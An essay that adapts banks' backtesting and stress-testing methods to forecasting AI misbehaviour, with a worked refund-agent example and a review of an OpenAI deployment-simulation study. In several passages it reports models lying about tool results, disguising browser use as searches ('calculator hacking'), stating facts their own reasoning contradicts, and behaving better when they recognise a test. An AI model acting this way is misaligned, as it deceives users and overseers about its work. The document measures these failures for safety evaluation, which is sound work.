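# Backtesting and stress scenarios from finance as templates for evaluating AI behaviour

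## How banks test their risk models, and what an AI evaluator could borrow

Banks use statistical models to forecast how much money they might lose, and banks and their supervisors check those models in three ways. Backtesting compares forecasts with what later happened, with both the forecasts and the scoring rule fixed in advance. Scenario analysis estimates how a bank would fare under specified bad conditions, such as a deep recession. Reverse stress testing starts from an unacceptable outcome, such as insolvency, and searches for the conditions that would produce it. Companies that build or run AI systems have a comparable problem, because they must judge before release how often a system will misbehave, even though its users, tools and attackers' methods will keep changing afterwards.

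### What a bank's risk model forecasts

A bank with a trading desk holds shares, bonds and other contracts whose prices move every day. Its risk model takes the bank's positions at the close of business and estimates how far their value could fall by the next close. Banks usually report this estimate as value at risk (VaR), the loss that the model forecasts the portfolio will not exceed on a stated share of days, such as 99%. A one-day VaR of $5 million at 99% means that the model estimates a 1% chance of losing more than $5 million tomorrow. A day on which the loss exceeds the VaR forecast is called an exception.

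Banks check such a forecast mostly by counting exceptions. Many were already doing this when the *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) added the check to international bank rules. The framework came from the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from many countries agree common standards. A 99% model should produce two or three exceptions on average over the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Under the 1996 rules, banks counted their exceptions every quarter over the previous twelve months, and the supervisor's response depended on whether the count fell in a green, yellow or red zone.

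Banks calculate VaR as if the portfolio will stay as it was at the close, but traders buy and sell all day, so the actual profit or loss also includes trades the model didn't cover. In 1996 the Basel Committee urged banks to develop the ability to compare VaR with both the actual result and the result they would have had if nobody had traded. A company that rewrites an AI system's instructions midway through a forecast period will similarly struggle to work out what it has tested.

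VaR also doesn't measure how large a loss beyond the threshold will be. Two banks can each have two exceptions in a year, with one losing slightly more than forecast and the other going bankrupt. A bank avoids bankruptcy by absorbing losses with its capital, which is its shareholders' money. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $8 from shareholders and $92 from depositors and lenders can lose $8 before anyone else's money is at stake. To find out whether $8 is enough, the bank has to consider much worse days than a VaR model describes. It does this through stress testing, which includes scenario analysis and reverse stress testing.

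### Stress tests after the 2008 crisis

The stress tests banks ran before the 2008 crisis were mild. According to the Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009), the scenarios banks called severe typically produced losses of no more than one quarter's earnings. The tests relied on data from a long calm period, and scenarios copied from past crises could not cover the new products at the centre of the 2008 crisis. Risk managers who wanted harsher scenarios had trouble persuading senior managers, who often thought such scenarios implausible.

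Reverse stress testing was partly an answer to that last problem. An industry body, the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group, recommended it in August 2008, and the Basel Committee included it in its principles in May 2009. The Committee gives the example of a bank with large holdings of complex credit products, which could have asked what would cause losses on the scale of the crisis, and then whether its hedges would still work in a market with few buyers. A short, specific route to insolvency is harder for a board to dismiss than a proposed scenario, which it can call far-fetched before anybody has costed it.

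The Basel Committee's current guidelines, *Stress testing* (2026), keep both forms. They describe an adverse scenario as "severe but plausible" and define a reverse stress test much as the 2009 text did. Supervisors still seem to underuse reverse stress tests, since the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), a research centre at the London School of Economics, recommends using them more often.

In early 2009, US supervisors ran the best-known scenario analysis on the country's 19 largest bank holding companies. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) gives the results. Supervisors estimated each firm's losses and income over two years under two economic scenarios, one in line with the consensus forecast and one considerably worse. Estimated losses in the worse scenario totalled about $600 billion. All 19 firms had met the minimum capital requirements at the end of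 2008, but supervisors found that ten needed more capital, $185 billion in total. Deals made and income earned since the end of 2008 reduced that to about $75 billion. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that those ten firms had added more than $77 billion of common equity by November.

The Federal Reserve said its loss estimates came from a "what-if" exercise and were not forecasts, so nobody can backtest them in the ordinary way. A recession milder than the scenario doesn't show that the loss estimate was wrong, because the estimate was conditional on a recession that did not happen.

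The law professor Kathryn Judge writes in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that in stress tests now, the regulator usually supplies the scenario, the bank supplies data, and the regulator's own model computes how the bank would fare. A bank that comes out too weak usually has to build up capital by holding back dividends and share buybacks. Judge attributes much of the rigour of the 2009 round to the public money already backing it.

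### How developers evaluate AI systems before release

Evaluation of an AI system typically starts with a set of test inputs, which may be questions, requests, or longer tasks in a simulated workplace. The developer runs the model on them, and a grader, either a person or another model, labels each output as a failure or not. The share of failures is the misbehaviour rate, usually given per 100,000 conversations or tasks. A bank's accounts show a trading loss the same evening, but a forbidden promise in the middle of a chat is counted only if a grader finds it, so a careless grader can make a bad system look good.

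Developers also use red teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. The practice comes from Cold War military exercises, according to Emerj's *Lessons from Microsoft's Responsible AI Journey*. A red team that breaks a system has found a real weakness, but the team's success rate is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter it.

The same doubt applies to the test inputs. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which a system was tested and those it meets in use. For example, questions that staff write in tidy English in spring will not match what customers type on their phones the week after Christmas. One remedy is deployment simulation, in which evaluators replay the openings of real past conversations with an unreleased model and grade its replies. These inputs are realistic, but they may still differ from what future users type.

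Two further problems have no close counterpart on a trading desk. The first is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in use, whereas share prices are the same whether or not a bank is testing its risk model. The second is capability surprise, which occurs when a new model has an ability that tests and trends from earlier models gave little reason to expect. A new financial product without a loss history poses a similar problem, but a bank chooses to start trading it.

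It also matters whether the evaluator tests a language model alone or a deployed system, which adds instructions, databases and tools to the model. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* points out that testers of a finished application can, and sometimes must, look at the steps inside it as well as the final answer. Its example is a hospital tool that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks. Amanda Craig Deckard of Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI said in the company's podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* that the gap in best practice is perhaps wider for testing whole systems than for testing models.

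### Three meanings of "AI stress test"

A search for "AI stress test" mostly turns up tests other than those of AI behaviour. Financial regulators use the phrase for tests of whether banks could withstand shocks caused by AI. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England plans a scenario involving the most capable AI models for 2027. Consultants and risk managers use the phrase for tests of the AI tools that banks run. Ankura's *Stress-Testing AI Models*, for example, uses a case study of a loan-default model that broke down under COVID pandemic conditions.

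The subject here is the use of bank methods to test how any AI system behaves, whether or not a bank owns it. The literature on this is thin. The most ambitious attempt comes from two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying three quantities: the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt that the bank would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee carry the formula over to an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions as well as producing text:

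expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

The blast radius takes the place of the amount outstanding. It stands for how much the harmful action can reach.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that such AI agents have no equivalent of a bank's capital. They propose containment instead, meaning limits on what an agent can do or damage, such as spending caps, human review and rollback to an earlier state. This seems right for harms that money cannot undo, but less obviously right for a shop that can set aside a budget for wrong refunds. Their formula is untested. They use illustrative numbers throughout and call calibrating it to real deployments the central open problem.

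### Microsoft's comparison of eight fields

Judge's case study is part of a Microsoft project on what AI testers could learn from other fields. In December 2024 the company's Office of Responsible AI gathered independent experts from civil aviation, cybersecurity, financial services, genome editing, medical devices, nanoscience, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals. Microsoft published the case studies in 2025 with its own summary, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*.

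According to the summary, aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals rely on strict testing before anything reaches the public, which gives strong assurance of safety but is expensive and slow to adapt. In cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where the thing under test and its surroundings keep changing each other, the rules are more adaptive, and tests may serve more to inform people about risk than to trigger enforcement. Microsoft adds that choices made early in a field's history are hard to undo, and that risk thresholds in genome editing and nanoscience are difficult to set before anyone knows the application.

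Microsoft sells AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in how strictly governments test them before release. Its contrast also slightly oversimplifies bank tests. According to Judge, a weak result usually stops a bank from paying its shareholders, so the tests do more than provide information. Perhaps bank tests can be adaptive because they recur. A supervisor who chose too gentle a scenario this year can choose a harsher one next year, while the bank keeps trading.

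A customer-service agent is more like a bank than an aircraft because its users learn what works on it and its owner keeps changing it. This is a reason to test it repeatedly after release, as well as before. Testing after release is easy to neglect. Craig Deckard noted in the podcast that drug companies do not always carry out the post-market monitoring that regulators require (Microsoft).

### The refund agent

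Suppose an online retailer wants to put an AI agent in charge of its customer chat. As is common, the agent runs on a language model that the retailer rents from a developer, who replaces the model from time to time. The agent's four tools let it look up an order, search the written refund policy, refund a customer's card and hand the conversation to a member of staff. Most users want to know where their parcel is. Some are angry, a few falsely claim that a product is broken, and a very few are professional fraudsters who share tips on which wording gets a refund.

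The retailer records a failure when a refund is promised or paid against its policy, for instance on goods returned after the deadline. Promises count because a customer may hold the retailer to them. The retailer also has to write down before launch how it will classify borderline cases. For example, "I'll see what I can do" is probably not a promise, but "you'll have the money by Friday" is. If the retailer decides these cases after reading the results, it can make almost any forecast look correct.

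The retailer forecasts 10 such failures in every 100,000 conversations, or one in 10,000. An exception to a 99% VaR forecast should occur once in 100 days, so the retailer is trying to measure something a hundred times rarer. But a busy chat service may handle more conversations in a day than a bank has trading days in a year. Like a count of VaR exceptions, the retailer's forecast ignores size. A wrongly refunded phone case and a wrongly refunded sofa each count as one failure, so the retailer needs separate figures for the amounts refunded.

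For a backtest, the retailer would release the agent, have a grader label real conversations for a month and compare the count with the forecast. A scenario analysis might cover the week of a product recall, when the policy changes overnight and thousands of people demand their money back at once. The forecast of 10 per 100,000 was not meant for such a week. For a reverse stress test, the retailer would choose a loss it could not accept, say $1 million in forbidden refunds in one weekend, and look for the combination of customers, tool faults and missing spending caps that would cause it.

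## Backtesting: scoring a forecast of misbehaviour against what happened

Even a correct forecast of 10 failures per 100,000 conversations will rarely match the count exactly. Before the retailer launches its refund agent, it has to decide how large a difference between the forecast and the count it will attribute to chance. Bank supervisors have had an explicit rule for this since 1996, and anyone who borrows it should know how often it gives the wrong answer.

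### The Basel zones

An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. The Basel Committee put a count of 0 to 4 in the green zone, 5 to 9 in the yellow zone and 10 or more in the red zone. A green result needs no response. A yellow result could come from a good model or a bad one, so the supervisor asks the bank for more information. After a red result, the supervisor presumes the model is faulty. The bank usually has to hold more capital after a yellow or red result.

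The Committee calculated the chance of each number of exceptions with the binomial distribution, which assumes that every day has the same chance of an exception and that days are independent. Under these assumptions, a correct model has five or more exceptions, and so leaves the green zone through bad luck, in 10.8% of years. If losses exceed VaR on 2% of days, twice the allowed rate, the model still has four or fewer exceptions and stays in the green zone in 43.9% of years.

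If daily results follow a normal distribution, a VaR only about 12% too low is enough for losses to exceed it at twice the allowed rate.

Moving the boundary reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If supervisors waited for seven exceptions before acting, they would wrongly suspect 1.4% of correct models, but they would pass 76.4% of models that produce exceptions at double the allowed rate. The Committee therefore used three zones instead of a single pass mark. It admitted that the test was weak but still preferred it to a purely judgemental standard.

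The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, part of its later rulebook, keeps the same boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber. In 1996 the Committee urged banks to count exceptions both with and without the effect of later trading. It now requires them to do so and to use the higher number.

### Testing the count and the timing

Statisticians more often judge a count with a likelihood-ratio test. The standard one for VaR comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. It compares how probable the observed count is under the forecast rate with how probable it is under the rate that fits the data best. With n days or conversations, x failures and a forecast rate of p, the statistic is

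LR = 2 × [x × ln(x ÷ np) + (n − x) × ln((n − x) ÷ (n − np))]

Here np is the expected number of failures and ln is the natural logarithm. If x is zero, the first term is zero. LR is zero when x equals np and grows as the difference between them increases. If the forecast is right and the sample is large, LR exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so 3.84 is the usual threshold for rejecting a forecast.

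For a bank with 250 days of data, counts from one to six pass and counts of seven or more fail. A count of zero also fails, with an LR of 5.0, because a forecast can be wrong by being too cautious. The Basel zones, however, treat zero as green. The 3.84 threshold is only approximate with so few expected exceptions. A correct model has no exceptions in 8.1% of years, so rejecting models with a count of zero would alone reject more than 5% of correct models.

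Neither the zones nor Kupiec's test accounts for when the exceptions happen. Six exceptions scattered over a year may be bad luck, but six in a row suggest that the model has not adjusted to a change in the market. The econometrician Peter Christoffersen published a test for such clustering in 1998. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) explains the test and applies it to US banks.

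Christoffersen's test uses two rates. Call the chance of an exception after a day without one a, and the chance of an exception after a day with one b. If exceptions are independent, a and b are equal. The likelihood of a year's sequence of days is

L = (1 − a)^N00 × a^N01 × (1 − b)^N10 × b^N11

where N01 is the number of times an exception followed a day without one, N11 is the number of times an exception followed another exception, and N00 and N10 count the days without an exception in the same way. The evaluator calculates L twice, first with the best-fitting separate values of a and b and then with a single rate for both. The statistic is twice the logarithm of the first result divided by the second, and the threshold is again 3.84.

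Suppose two banks each have six exceptions in 250 days. Both pass Kupiec's test with an LR of 3.6. The clustering statistic is about 0.3 for the first bank if none of its exceptions fall on adjacent days, and about 38 for the second if its exceptions fall on six consecutive days. The clustering test compares each day only with the day before, so it would miss exceptions on every other day for a fortnight. O'Brien and Szerszen therefore add a later test, which uses the number of days between exceptions.

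### How bank models did in 2007 and 2008

Banks' VaR models produced too few exceptions (days with losses beyond VaR) before the financial crisis and far too many during it. O'Brien and Szerszen studied five large US banks and dated the start of the crisis to June 2007. Before then, losses exceeded VaR on 0% to 0.4% of days at the four banks with long enough records. During the crisis, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7% to 10% of days at the five banks.

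Over the two periods combined, four of the five banks had exception rates that were statistically indistinguishable from 1%. A supervisor who checked only the long-run average would have passed them. All five failed the test for clustering, since almost all their exceptions fell in the crisis. The clustering test isn't enough on its own either. The bank with exceptions on 10% of days showed no significant clustering within the crisis period, because its exception rate was high throughout.

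Single banks also had far more exceptions than expected. *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) lists the exceptions that three banks reported for 2007 at the 99% level, when each should have had two or three. JPMorgan Chase had eight, Credit Suisse nine and UBS 29. All of UBS's came in the second half of the year. UBS (2009) reported another 25 in the last quarter of 2008 alone. The count fell to two in the following quarter, after UBS improved the model and added the recent months of large price swings to its data.

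UBS's 16 exceptions in the third quarter of 2007 were its first since 1998, according to Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. A correct 99% model would have produced about 21 exceptions over those eight and a half years, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of producing none. UBS's forecasts had therefore been far too cautious for years before the crisis, which would have kept the bank in the green zone every quarter but did not prevent the 16 exceptions once markets changed.

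The models failed for more than one reason. Banks estimated VaR from one to five years of past prices, about three on average, so calm years still dominated the data well into the crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' figures with GARCH models, which raise their forecasts quickly after large price swings. In the crisis, the GARCH models had fewer exceptions and no clustering, but still more exceptions than they should have had. Their forecasts also rose too much after large one-day losses. At UBS, fresher data would not have been enough, because the bank's model treated the top-rated slices of complex mortgage securities like ordinary top-rated company bonds, as Jorion describes.

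Exceptions did help at least one bank. In December 2006 Goldman Sachs noticed that its mortgage desk had lost more than its VaR for several days in a row. It investigated and cut its exposure, which Jorion credits for its better results in the summer of 2007. The warning came from the desk's losses rather than the firm-wide count, since Goldman as a whole had only three exceptions in 2006 at the 95% level, where 13 would be normal.

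Some of the excess may have been deliberate. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, examined 497 quarterly reports from large banks in the US, Europe and Canada. A correct model would average 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, its exceptions in the next quarter rose by 1.17. Begley and colleagues argue that banks short of capital chose assumptions that reduced their reported VaR, because a smaller VaR immediately lowers the capital requirement and any penalty comes later.

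The study found that banks just over the boundary of the green zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just under it. A bank with five exceptions may well have a worse model than a bank with four, but the idea that weak banks had weak models does not easily explain so large a difference. A bank that has already left the green zone also has less to lose from further exceptions. An AI developer that wants to release a model has a similar motive to forecast a low misbehaviour rate, which is a reason to have somebody else hold the forecast and do the scoring.

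*An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) reports that bank VaR went back to being too cautious after the crisis. Such caution can make later exception counts misleading. According to Risk.net's *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes*, about three dozen US banks had a combined 10 to 30 exceptions a quarter from late 2021 to early 2023, up from at most seven a quarter in the preceding year and a half. Together, 36 correct models would produce about 23 exceptions a quarter, so the earlier low counts look wrong, although the article presents the later rise as a severe test of the models.

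### Backtesting the refund agent

The first step is to define the failure, which the retailer has mostly done, though it still needs to choose a unit for counting failures. If the agent makes the same forbidden promise three times in one chat, that should count as one failure, because the forecast is a rate per conversation.

Next, the retailer makes sure the grader stays the same throughout the test. If a language model does the grading, the retailer keeps the same version and instructions, and has staff check every conversation the model flags. Switching to a better grader halfway through could make the agent suddenly appear to get worse.

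Then it writes down the forecast, the number of conversations it will grade and the rule for judging the result, and gives a dated copy to someone outside the team. The forecast might come from replaying past conversations through the new model, as OpenAI has done, or from a pilot. The backtest only requires that the forecast cannot change afterwards.

The number of conversations determines how much the test can detect. With 200,000 conversations, a rate of 10 per 100,000 implies 20 failures. The Basel Committee's method for setting the zones works for any sample size, so the retailer can calculate its own boundaries:

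| | Bank, 250 days | Retailer, 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 2.5 | 20 |
| Green | 0–4 | 0–27 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 28–38 |
| Red | 10 or more | 39 or more |
| Chance that a correct forecast leaves green | 11% | 5% |
| Chance of staying green at twice the forecast rate | 44% | 2% |

The retailer's test is much better than the bank's because the retailer expects eight times as many failures. If it graded only 25,000 conversations, it would expect 2.5 failures, and its test would be about as weak as the bank's. A busy service can collect enough data for the larger test in weeks, whereas a bank would need eight years.

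The retailer then samples real conversations at random, across all hours, languages and products. It can't rely on complaints, since few customers complain about a refund they should not have received. The agent has to stay the same during the test. If the developer replaces the underlying model after two weeks, the retailer should start a new count.

Suppose staff confirm 35 failures in the 200,000 conversations. If the forecast was right, the chance of 35 or more is about 0.15%. For Kupiec's test, the first term in the brackets is 35 × ln(35 ÷ 20), or 19.6, and the second is almost exactly −15. Twice their sum is about 9.2, far above 3.84, so the retailer should reject the forecast. The observed rate is 17.5 per 100,000, and with 95% confidence the true rate for that month lies between about 12 and 24.

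On the Basel scale, the same 35 failures fall only in the yellow zone. A correct forecast would land in the red zone about once in 10,000 tests, so reaching it takes much stronger evidence than failing a statistical test at the usual 5% level. Either standard is defensible, but the retailer has to choose one before it sees the count.

Neither test shows why there were more failures than forecast. The mix of users may have changed, or the forecast may have been too low from the start. The timing of the failures can help explain the excess. The 0.15% figure holds only if failures are independent, which they aren't when fraudsters share a successful wording. If 16 of the 35 failures came from one group over one weekend, the other 19 would be close to the forecast. The Basel Committee makes a similar allowance for banks, because a sudden market shift can cause many exceptions for a single reason.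 The supervisor may then respond differently than to ten separate incidents. The Committee wants such allowances to be very rare, and the retailer should be as strict. All 35 failures still count, because the forecast covered all users, including fraudsters.

Applying Christoffersen's test to consecutive conversations would not reveal much, because hundreds of unrelated chats may come between two attempts by the same group, so it is better to test days. With about 6,700 conversations a day, the retailer should expect an average of 0.67 failures a day, and three or more on only about one day a month. It could treat each day with three or more failures as an exception and test whether these days cluster, although it would need many months of data. It should also look at the counts for each product type and each language separately, as Goldman's experience suggests.

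### When no failures appear

Before launch, the retailer might test the agent on 1,000 conversations and find no failures. With 95% confidence, this would show only that the failure rate is below about 300 per 100,000, so the rate could still be well above 10 per 100,000. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

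For a test of 1,000 conversations, the limit is 300 failures per 100,000, which is 30 times the retailer's forecast. An agent that failed 100 times per 100,000, ten times the forecast, would still have no failures in that test 37% of the time.

To show that the rate is below 10 per 100,000, the retailer would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure. An agent whose true rate was exactly 10 per 100,000 would have only a 5% chance of achieving that, so the agent has to be considerably better than the forecast for the retailer to have a good chance of proving it this way.

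### When the grader makes mistakes

The count of 35 assumed that staff had checked every flagged conversation. Without that check, even a grader that seems excellent can invalidate the backtest. Suppose the grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags only 0.05% of good conversations, and the true failure rate matches the forecast of 10 per 100,000. In every 100,000 conversations, the grader catches nine of the ten failures and raises about 50 false alarms among the other 99,990. The reported rate is then about 59 per 100,000, almost six times the true rate.

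In the retailer's sample of 200,000, this would mean about 118 flagged conversations against a forecast of 20. The retailer would reject a correct forecast because the grader had flagged about 100 harmless conversations. This problem arises only when failures are rare. If the agent misbehaved in 10% of conversations, the same grader would flag about 9%, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

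In principle the retailer can correct for known grader errors:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives back 10 per 100,000. But the correction is accurate only if the retailer knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the retailer assumes 0.05% and the rate is really 0.06%, the corrected figure is 21 per 100,000. If the rate is really 0.04%, the corrected figure is slightly below zero, which is impossible.

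Having people read everything the grader flags is safer, and 118 conversations is perhaps a day or two of work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the grader missed. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations would hardly help, because only about two of the remaining 199,882 contain a failure. Staff can mix known failures that resemble the real ones into the conversations being graded and count how many the grader flags. If it catches 90% of them, the 35 confirmed failures imply about 39 in total. For refunds that were paid rather than only promised, the retailer can also check each one against the order date and the policy, without using a language model to interpret the chat.

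### When the method comes after the results

In investment management, "backtesting" usually means running a trading strategy on past prices to see how much it would have made, a looser sense than in bank supervision. Because the outcomes are already known, a researcher can keep adjusting the strategy until it looks profitable, a problem known as backtest overfitting. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014), by David Bailey, Marcos López de Prado and co-authors, calculates how quickly this can happen. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than about 45 independent versions of a strategy whose expected return is zero should expect the best one to show an annual return about as large as its volatility, which would be a respectable result for a real fund.

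The retailer could do the same thing with forecasting methods. Suppose it tries 20 unrelated methods on last month's conversations, none of them any good, and each has a 5% chance of matching the count by luck. The chance that at least one matches is 64%. A report that describes only the matching method would look like good evidence that the method works.

Changing the scoring rule has the same effect, and may not feel like cheating to the people who do it. After seeing 35 failures, a manager might argue that seven of the promises were too vague to bind the company. Removing those seven leaves 28, Kupiec's statistic drops from 9.2 to 2.8, and the forecast passes. The manager may be right, but the forecast of 20 also included promises of that kind, so the comparison is fair only if the retailer recalculates the forecast without them.

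The retailer can use January's conversations to improve the definition or pick a better forecasting method, as long as it records how many alternatives it tried and then tests the chosen one on February's conversations.

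## Replaying past conversations to predict how a new model will behave

For a backtest, a developer has to forecast a new model's behaviour before the public has used it. One way to do this is deployment simulation, which replays past conversations using the unreleased model. In the main study of this method, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often a new ChatGPT model would misbehave and then checked the forecasts against its real conversations. Their study is probably the closest thing to a published backtest of AI behaviour.

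### The five steps

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and discards everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product. The team simulates only one reply, because simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in early experiments.
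3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any important discoveries to its list, freezes the grader's instructions for each kind of failure and counts. The share of replies with a given failure is the forecast of its rate after release.
5. After release, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two rates. It also checks whether the list missed any important kind of failure.

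The last step makes this a backtest. A score on a developer's usual set of difficult prompts has no direct counterpart after release.

### What OpenAI forecast, and how blind the forecast was

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use, and about 200,000 from each earlier model. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, coding agents and any conversation with a file attached, so the results describe only part of what people do with these models.

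For GPT-5.4 the team tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern content that OpenAI forbids or treats as sensitive, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly concern deceptive conduct, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model has not done. GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation, so the rates are per 100,000 replies, not conversations.

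The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, and only those for GPT-5.4 were blind. It registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, long after the two weeks of measurement had ended. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the second set was also blind, but unlike a bank's VaR figure, it was made after the period it covered. Both sets used the same categories, scoring rule and statistical tests.

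The team compared its forecasts with two simpler methods. The first was to predict that each failure would be as common as it was with the preceding model, GPT-5.2. The second used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a standard test of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary use, so the team used the three earlier models to estimate the relationship between the two failure rates and converted GPT-5.4's scores accordingly. This second method covers only nine of the content categories.

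After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in these comparisons, both of which had favoured the simulation. The forecasts from challenging prompts contained a calculation error, and somebody had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues report the results at all three stages:

| Simulation forecasts | Closer than GPT-5.2's rate | Closer than challenging prompts |
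|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 categories (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Each p-value is the chance of an average score at least this favourable to the simulation if the two methods were equally good. The forecasts from before the release did not convincingly beat either alternative. The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts, but the correction reduced their average lead by about a third. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. The simulation never showed a significant overall gain over assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would persist. The paper's July 2026 revision changes some wording but not these results.

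### Where the forecasts were right and wrong

The simulation did best at predicting which way a rate would move. Across the three changes of model, 13 rates in the nine content categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so for seven. Only four of the 13 come from GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts. The simulation got all four right and the challenging prompts got two.

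The gap between the simulation and the challenging prompts is a little smaller than it looks, because three of the challenging prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, which the team counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. But because every model had a perfect score on the extremism test, it gave no warning that the real rate of extremist content would rise more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

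The forecast rates also tracked the real ones closely. Across 60 forecast-outcome pairs from three releases, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7.

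These figures are less impressive than they sound, because some failures are a hundred times more common than others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both. The methods differ much more in individual categories:

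| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. The rate of such lying more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. Anyone relying on GPT-5.2's rate would not have expected the increase.

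The worst error was on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall to less than a sixth of its previous level, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

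Fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, affected the overall comparison more. The scoring rule gives common failures more weight, and without this category the simulation would have had a better average score than GPT-5.2's rates. However, dropping a category after seeing the results is the kind of change that can make almost any forecast look good.

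Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was more accurate than reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only three of the other nine. This split favours the simulation. The error of a no-change forecast equals the size of the change, so selecting the large changes selects the categories where that forecast did worst. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be. The better argument for the simulation is that developers need warning of changes when deciding whether to release a model, and a no-change forecast can never provide it.

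### Finding failures that nobody had listed

Detecting calculator hacking is also the audit's one success. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period. The automated audit found calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before releasing the model, even though the old conversations used for the replay did not contain it.

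The team says that finding one fairly common failure in retrospect is limited evidence that the audit would find others. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team concludes that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

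### Changed conversations or an unfaithful test

A forecast from replayed conversations can be wrong because people have started to use the model differently, or because the test environment does not behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after release.

When GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, the model and the conversations are the same as in real use, so any difference from its real failure rate, beyond chance, must come from the test environment. If GPT-5.4 also replays GPT-5.2's conversations in the same environment, the difference between the two replay results comes from the conversations.

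The test environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was that the tests ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, and says it has since fixed this. Environment error can also partly cancel the other kind of error, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is faithful.

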